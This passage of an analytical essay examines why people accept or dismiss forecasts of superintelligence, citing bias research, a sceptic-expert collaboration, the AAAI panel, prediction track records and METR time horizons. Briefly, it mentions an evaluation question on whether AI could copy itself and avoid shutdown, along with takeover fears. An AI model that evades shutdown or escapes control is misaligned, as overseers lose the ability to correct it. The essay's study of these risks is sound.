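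Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people came to worry openly about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any single moment that made it acceptable. Concern can become respectable gradually, as more people speak up and surveys show that researchers are worried. Later events support her. In May 2023 prominent AI researchers signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, and according to Fisher and Severini, the UN Secretary-General responded in less than two weeks with proposals for global governance.

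Latané and Darley measured what students did, not what they believed. A student who stayed seated may have suspected a fire all along, so the experiment is better evidence about why worried people keep quiet than about why others don't believe there is danger. Other people's calm can also be informative. The actors were pretending to be calm, but an AI researcher who isn't worried may have good reasons.

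### Avoiding unwelcome conclusions

Some people may look for reasons to think superintelligence isn't coming because it would be bad if it were. Yampolskiy suggests that this is true of many sceptics. Researchers and executives whose careers depend on AI have a financial reason to think it safe. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggested that superintelligence could threaten people's self-worth, since it is hard to feel capable when computers may soon surpass you. One commenter on the forum post about concreteness admits to preferring "some intellectual distance" to being depressed, and suspects that many others do the same without saying so.

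A related habit is ignoring conclusions one can't act on. This may be sensible, since a nurse with no influence over AI companies gains little by spending her evenings on forecasts. She makes a mistake only if she goes from thinking "there is no use thinking about it" to thinking "it won't happen".

Yampolskiy doesn't test his explanations, and the financial one fits later events poorly. He expected people in the industry to play down the danger, but the UN Secretary-General, responding to the 2023 statement, said the alarm was loudest from the developers themselves. Self-interest can also lead companies to exaggerate, because investors like to hear that a product will transform the world. A wish to avoid bad news doesn't explain why people also dismiss good news, such as AI that cures most diseases.

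### Habits that push towards belief

People can also expect exponential growth to continue when it won't. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" for technology on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Fisher and Severini recount that he later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Someone who has just learned about exponential growth bias may be especially prone to this error, because they can start to mistake any doubt about a curve for a failure to understand it.

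Vivid stories can also affect which futures seem real. After reading an engaging blog post about superintelligence, Wulfsohn became preoccupied with what he calls the "god scenario", in which an all-powerful machine arrives suddenly and either saves humanity or destroys it. If asked, he would have put its probability at much less than 50%, yet slower or tamer futures felt unreal to him and he rarely thought about them. He got past this partly because his research made him think concretely about other scenarios.

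Extra details make a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason. Readers of a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* could easily make the same mistake. A story that depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has only about a 33% chance of being true.

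Some people also want the story to be true. Wulfsohn was terrified by the god scenario but also tremendously excited, and he liked working on whatever he thought was humanity's most important problem. A belief that makes someone's work so important is hard to give up. Later, once he thought he could contribute more in less extreme scenarios, he wanted those to be more likely instead.

Critics compare Kurzweil's view to a religion partly because he has called the singularity humanity's "destiny". They may also discount a warning that comes from someone with a gloomy temperament. Fisher and Severini report that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributes the divide between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

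Belief can spread through a group as easily as dismissal. A newcomer among alarmed people takes cues from them, just as the students did from the calm actors, and may come to find doubt embarrassing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes the forecaster Peter McCluskey as saying he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central topic, that he mostly forgot there were smart people who thought recent AI was hype. A commenter on Wulfsohn's essay says that most people who work on existential risk from AI reject the extreme god scenario, but that many people on the edges of their community don't realise this. If so, some newcomers believe in that scenario because they think the experts do.

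The direct evidence for these habits consists mainly of personal accounts and is no stronger than the evidence for the habits that lead to dismissal.

### Sceptics and worried experts study the case together

If people dismiss the risks of advanced AI because they don't know the arguments, studying the arguments should change their minds. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, all of them AI safety researchers or other researchers who knew the subject well.

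The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Participants spent eight weeks reading background material, debating online and holding video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

| Median in each group | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
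| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

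The sceptics hardly changed their estimates. Six worried participants lowered theirs, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

This result doesn't extend to everyone who dismisses the idea. Rosenberg and colleagues studied only 22 people, chosen for disagreeing strongly and arguing well. Someone who has never thought about AI risk might still change their mind after an afternoon's reading. More importantly, the sceptics in the study doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, but they gave a 90% chance that it would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work this century. They therefore accepted much of what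 people usually find far-fetched about superintelligence. They disagreed about how soon AI would take over from humans and how dangerous that would be.

The two groups also had different starting points. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The worried participants thought about the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

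Of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues examined that events would settle by 2030, none was likely to close much of the gap on its own. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even that would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is more likely because people trust their peers to notice important new evidence than because of group loyalty.

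Small changes of mind are common when scientists collaborate with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of the researchers reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The sceptics in the AI study said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them more than theory would. Superforecasters in the LEAP survey have since raised their forecasts of AI's importance, perhaps for similar reasons.

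### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if every sceptic extrapolated in straight lines and every believer had read too much science fiction, that would not show whether superintelligence is near. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of where it came from, and people on all sides of this debate come close to committing it. Yampolskiy attributes much scepticism to bias and self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls pessimists about technology naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. They also cite the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace techno-optimism to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

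Why someone holds a belief affects how much weight other people should give it. If an executive would predict superintelligence regardless of the evidence, because investors like to hear it, listeners learn nothing from the prediction. They also learn nothing from a commentator's dismissal if the commentator would dismiss superintelligence regardless of the evidence, because it sounds like a film. But if the executive publishes measurements, or the commentator points out a flaw in them, their motives don't determine whether they are right.

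## How the singularity came to be seen as fringe

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers suggested telling the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. Seventeen years later, one of the panel's two chairs put his name to a paper urging governments to prepare for one. The idea had a poor reputation for most of the time in between, only partly because of arguments about whether it was true.

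### Science fiction and the "rapture for nerds"

Vinge was a science-fiction writer as well as a computer scientist, and his 1993 essay cites short stories by Greg Bear and Larry Niven. *The End Is A.I.*, a Popular Science essay from about 2014, treats the singularity's origin in science fiction as a reason to disbelieve it, and suggests that people in power may ignore it because they recognise it as science fiction.

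The essay is more persuasive about how little the stories explain where machine intelligence comes from. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), the intelligent villain grows out of a forgotten piece of a government security program, which Vinge explains in a few paragraphs of the final scene. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, true intelligence appears when an American and a Soviet defence computer start exchanging data that the audience never sees. Skynet, in *The Terminator*, simply "got smart". Someone who grew up on these stories could easily think that machines become intelligent by themselves once computers are fast enough. According to the essay, believers in the singularity make this mistake and rely on faith instead of an explanation.

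That is a fair criticism of anyone who argues only that computers keep getting faster, but it is less fair to Good, who at least proposed a mechanism, namely machines that are good at designing machines. The essay also quotes Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, who thought that AI was producing better specialised systems and wasn't heading towards general intelligence. IBM's Watson, for example, could win at *Jeopardy!* but couldn't play chess. Naam described the AI of his time well, but a single language model can now both translate text and write software.

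The essay's best-known phrase for the singularity is "the rapture for nerds", a reference to the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) uses a variant, "the rapture of the geeks", and describes the singularity as a fusion of religion with love of technology. Kurzweil's predictions do resemble the rapture. He expects never to die, and the date he gives for machines overtaking people falls within many of his readers' lifetimes.

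But anyone who expects an enormous change soon, including people who worry about pandemics, will sound urgent and ask for support. A better test of whether a belief is a faith is whether its holders say what would count against it. Vinge did when he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030. The essay's more serious complaint is that believers kept setting new deadlines after earlier forecasts of human-level AI failed.

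### Rejection by AI researchers

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of 25 researchers to consider the long-term effects of AI. The panel's brief mentions Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity alongside popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. One group of panellists suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and redirecting attention to shorter-term problems. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate how likely its different versions were.

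The interim report presents the scepticism of well-qualified people but gives almost no technical reasons for it, so readers could not check their reasoning. The closest it comes is a remark that AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, which AI scientists themselves found somewhat disappointing.

Bart Selman, one of the two chairs, wrote in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had felt warnings about risk came from outside AI and were perhaps "over-hyped". By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. Neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, made this possible, and Selman notes that the field did not predict the advance. Researchers who missed a breakthrough a few years away probably could not reliably predict what AI could or could not do in several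 decades.

Michael Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, did give technical reasons. He was responding to an open letter about AI from the Future of Life Institute and the alarming headlines about it. He wrote that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humanity is "purely science fiction". He thought an intelligence explosion contradicted what computer scientists already knew. Faster chips need factories that cost exponentially more to build, and physics limits how quickly a transistor can work. Many problems associated with intelligence have no known method that solves them both quickly and exactly. Littman argued that humans get by because they "cheat" and solve a simplified version in their heads.

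This last point weakens his case. If people get by with approximations, a machine could outdo them with better approximations, without solving anything exactly. Littman also assumed that the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from extending the trend towards faster chips. Good's argument is about better design, which could include better software for the same chips. The physical limits of chips don't show that machines must stop near the human level.

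Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but that nobody could work on them productively yet. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he made the same comparison about "evil superintelligence". He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation software had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could and still translated much worse than people did.

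Fortune (2016) reports that Ng didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one. He had been on the AAAI panel seven years earlier.

Ng's comparison depends heavily on the problem being centuries away, and he said he didn't know whether it was hundreds or thousands of years away. The comparison also ignores that nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

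### Clever arguments from odd people

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski offered a more general reason for suspicion in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years and have an excellent answer to every question. A listener who takes the "inside view" judges their arguments and may be convinced, while one who takes the "outside view" notices the robes, the remote compound and the way they all speak in unison, and concludes that this is a cult. Cegłowski thinks arguments for superintelligence should also be judged from the outside. He says its believers expect an all-powerful being, immortality and an imminent crisis, and that the more outlandish their ideas are, the more other enthusiasts respect them.

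He borrows part of this from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man found every "alternative" history he read convincing, until he noticed that they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own sense of being persuaded. This distrust can be reasonable. Suppose that one in 100 strange and elaborate theories is true, and that a reader finds 90% of the true ones convincing but also 60% of the false ones. A theory this reader finds convincing has only about a 1.5% chance of being true. If the reader found only 1% of the false ones convincing, the chance would be about 48%.

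Cegłowski's advice is therefore good for people who are easy to persuade and can't check a claim, but less useful when they can. A reader can test little in a long argument about what a future machine would want, as Cegłowski complained when he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". But other people can repeat a measurement of how much research AI systems can do, or find mistakes in it. The outside view can also change as different people come to believe the claim. In 2016 Cegłowski could point to billionaires and bloggers, but a listener applying his test today would also have to count many of the field's most respected scientists.

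Cegłowski's talk opens with an example that partly undermines its argument. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Cegłowski calls this a legitimate concern, even though it sounds absurd. The physicists settled it by calculating a satisfactory margin of safety, which they could do because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands intelligence that well, which is a reason to doubt both confident predictions of an intelligence explosion and confident denials.

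The talk still finds new readers. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June.

### Profit and distraction

Other critics focus more on who gains from talk of superintelligence than on whether it is possible. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan (2025) calls the prophecy "a strategy for power". He thinks AI companies warn of catastrophe because it makes them look like humanity's indispensable guardians. In his view, such talk also helps justify enormous valuations for companies without a clear path to profit, since ordinary business measures seem irrelevant to a company building humanity's last invention. He argues that forecasts of AGI in five to 20 years are convenient because the date is near enough to attract investment but distant enough to postpone accountability.

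O'Sullivan illustrates this with OpenAI's attempt to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board doubted Altman's candour, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that profit mattered more than saving humanity. The episode is good evidence that commercial pressure can defeat a board, but weak evidence about whether the people involved believed their own warnings, and no evidence about whether superintelligence is coming.

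His other charge is that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from harm that AI already does. He mentions algorithms that direct warehouse workers' every movement, content moderators traumatised by the material they review, and police forces that use biased prediction software. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in a 2024 paper that the pursuit of AGI produces systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its supporters use the language of safety to avoid accountability. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and about how they are connected.

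Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

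On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third. Only the second study gave a hint that the catastrophe headlines distracted people from immediate harms. People who had read them thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third study found no such drop. In all the groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

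This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But O'Sullivan's complaint is mostly about institutions. He argues that governments write their strictest rules for hypothetical future systems, and that young researchers follow the funding towards superintelligence. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so one problem can displace another there even if the public worries about both, a possibility Hoes and Gilardi didn't test.

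### Scepticism as a political tool

Companies could also profit from doubt about superintelligence. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum described how scepticism about it might be politicised, meaning that people would express it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main example was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking causes cancer, so that governments would have no reason to regulate cigarettes. Industry groups and opponents of regulation later did the same with acid rain and global warming.

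Baum thought that superintelligence was unusually well suited to this strategy. Large companies might build it and would want to avoid regulation. Sceptical experts already existed, so companies wouldn't need to pay for any. The uncertainty would also be hard to resolve, because nobody can study a superintelligence before someone builds one, whereas climate scientists can already measure moderate warming. The people who understand AI best are often those building it, which Baum compared to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

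He also described a milder version, in which AI researchers play down superintelligence to protect their field. Big promises had hurt AI before. In 1973 the critical Lighthill report led Britain's Science Research Council to cut its support, and researchers who had lived through such cuts had good reason to dislike talk of machines that surpass humanity. The AAAI panel's plan to reassure the public is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with the panellists believing what they wrote.

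Baum found no advertising campaigns or other expensive efforts to spread doubt about superintelligence, and he thought much of the scepticism was honest intellectual debate. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He also anticipated O'Sullivan's charge, noting that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

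### How the idea became respectable

In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, whose earlier letter Littman had criticised, launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

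Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories as varied as Hinton and Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. More than 71,000 people have signed. The signatures show that public figures from opposing parties no longer fear looking foolish for mentioning superintelligence. They don't show that the signatories expect it soon, since a person can want to ban something they think is 50 years away.

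Some AI researchers have also changed their position. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) argued that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They also include Eric Horvitz, who chaired the 2008–09 panel with Selman, and Sheila McIlraith, a member of that panel.

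By then recursive self-improvement was ordinary news. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, appeared a week after several AI executives joined a call to slow the technology down. It quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, who calls fully autonomous self-improvement probably the worst idea in history. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, takes a calmer view in the same article, pointing out that researchers have for years used old models to help build new ones.

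In November 2026 AI executives were publicly arguing about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said humans should stay in charge. Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). In 2009 the AAAI panel had treated such questions mainly as a public misconception to correct.

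### Those who still call it hype

In autumn 2025 the technology writer Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, compared discussions of how to control superintelligence to a lecture on fencing in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. Biologists would interrupt the speaker to ask why anyone expects to clone one. Newport thinks that a community which had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence existed began to assume that it would, once ChatGPT made anything seem possible. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trick for avoiding the question of how anyone would build such a machine.

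One of Newport's readers, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied in the comments that it would be sensible to discuss fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and the sceptics among them expected success in 15 years instead of five. Newport is right that believers need to explain how superintelligence would come about. But part of his evidence was that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, whereas Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it.

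More recent critics have had to address that progress. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) accepts that AI has become much better at tasks such as coding, where software can check the answer. He doubts that this carries over to the other abilities AI would need to improve itself, and he distrusts figures that appear shortly before Anthropic sells shares. In *Hyster-AI*, Eoin Higgins (2026) says fear of uncontrollable AI has no basis in reality, though he grants that recursive self-improvement is concerning "on the face of it".

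### What reputation and interest can show

An expert's reputation is most useful when the expert has made many similar judgements and learned how they turned out, as with a doctor who has seen a thousand cases of pneumonia. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, or a long series of failed ones, so neither the AAAI panel in 2009 nor Hinton in 2026 had that kind of experience. Their knowledge of how AI works still gives their views some weight, and Horvitz's present view deserves some extra because he publicly reported the opposite conclusion and had no obvious need to revisit it.

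A list of signatories can easily seem like stronger evidence of expert opinion than it is. Organisers invite people who are likely to agree, and nobody counts the experts who decline. Signatories also influence one another, so a statement with 22 authors does not represent 22 independent judgements. The AAAI panellists' judgements were not independent either, because they discussed the question for months before reporting their scepticism.

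Conflict of interest is even harder to interpret, because O'Sullivan and Baum together show that an AI company could profit from either exaggerating superintelligence or dismissing it. It also doesn't apply to everyone. Four of the September paper's 22 authors list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation, and most of the others work at universities or non-profit organisations.

A vested interest matters more when it determines which facts the public sees. A company can publish accurate figures and still mislead people by withholding unflattering ones, and outsiders can't correct for omissions they don't know about. Chan and colleagues call the indicators that AI companies currently volunteer "incomplete and uneven", and suggest that governments consider requiring companies to submit standard reports to officials and independent auditors.

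## How past predictions about AI have turned out

Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, whatever the forecaster stood to gain. Sceptics are right that people have predicted human-level AI within a generation ever since the 1950s, and that the dates keep passing. But since 2021, many forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### Dates that came too early

In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He had already been too optimistic in 1958, when he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would win the world chess championship and prove an important new theorem. Beating the world champion took 39 years, and proving a theorem as important as the Riemann hypothesis took 68. Good's twentieth-century date was also too early. Alan Turing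 expected that by 2000 a computer would fool 30% of its questioners in a five-minute typed conversation. His date was about 25 years early, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fooled 73% of its questioners in a 2025 experiment.

Promises like Simon's contributed to the "AI winters", periods when funders lost faith in the field. The first followed the Lighthill report of 1973. The second began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. These computers ran "expert systems", programs made of rules that engineers had collected from human specialists. The prominent researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky had warned colleagues of a coming winter three years earlier. The winters are good evidence that excitement about AI can far exceed results, but weaker evidence about today's systems, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

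Some well-known predictions can't be judged yet. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on the 2029 prediction. Its rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, so results from five-minute tests don't settle it.

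### A study of 95 predictions, and the mistake in it

Famous failures may not be typical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The data didn't support the old joke that people always expect AI to arrive just before they die. They did fit another joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which was the most common prediction. If forecasters were learning from events, the predicted wait should shrink as the date approaches. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* also notes that old and new predictions look much alike, but treats this as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore what happens.

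Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This was a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing how each person had arrived at a date, and counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as experts and the other 33 as non-experts. Good and Kurzweil ended up in both groups. Both researchers accept the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual field:

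| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. Researchers who work on AGI may give earlier dates because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The table can't show which group was more accurate, since many of the predicted dates hadn't arrived.

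Published predictions also over-represent people with something striking to say. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database apparently counts the whole survey as one prediction. The claim that experts have always said AI was 20 years away is therefore unfair to most of the experts of Michie's day.

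### Forecasters surprised by AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. By the time of the institute's review, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. One question was when an AI would perform at gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It happened in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, forecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI went on to achieve on three standard tests:

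| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes if the outcomes were independent. They weren't, because anyone who underestimated language models would get all four wrong. The superforecasters' error was therefore closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones, though it concerned the technology that mattered most.

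Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, did much better with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and grades 19 as right, nine as ambiguous or partly right and seven as wrong (these counts correct an addition error in the published totals). The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact score means little. Still, some of the correct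 predictions were very specific. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a reader of the evaluation pointed to a model trained that year with 3 × 10²⁵.

The technical predictions did better than the social ones. Kokotajlo agreed in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been wrong to expect a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. His technical errors included both overestimates and underestimates of progress. *Introducing AI 2027* points out that AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted.

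Kokotajlo's success is less impressive than it looks if many people wrote scenarios in 2021 and everyone has forgotten the bad ones. He says he was lucky to get some of the exact years right. But anyone can copy his method, which was to ask what people could do next with existing technology.

### Claims that AI had hit a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that bigger neural networks would not become reliable without a different kind of reasoning built into them. In 2024 many people made the narrower claim that pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) was producing smaller gains. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that progress had sped up early that year, according to an Epoch AI index that combines 37 benchmarks.

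These claims had some basis. Gains from one method can shrink while another takes over, as happened with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and software rewards it for correct answers. Marcus's complaint about reliability also still has some force. But the wall has been a poor prediction of what AI would achieve. In 2026 AI produced a computer-checked solution to one Millennium Prize problem, and the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis solved another. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, and Williams notes that others have independently verified the proof.

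### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI progress in units people can understand. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and calculates the horizon from a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks, gives a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Shortening the doubling time from 196 to 89 days raises the horizon's yearly growth from less than fourfold to 17-fold.

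*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, predicted that the growth of AI time horizons would fall back to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning had used up the cheap increases in computing power. By November 2026 that slowdown hadn't happened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the trend with harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The original GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

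People who follow this measure closely have still underestimated how fast it would rise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. About five weeks later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She also warned that METR's estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

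*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through that easier range around 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration but can't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards.

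Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people. AI usually finishes a task several times faster, so a model with a 16-hour horizon doesn't work alone for 16 hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, so METR doesn't think an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate them.

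In part of METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI, a task that needs more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Still, the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

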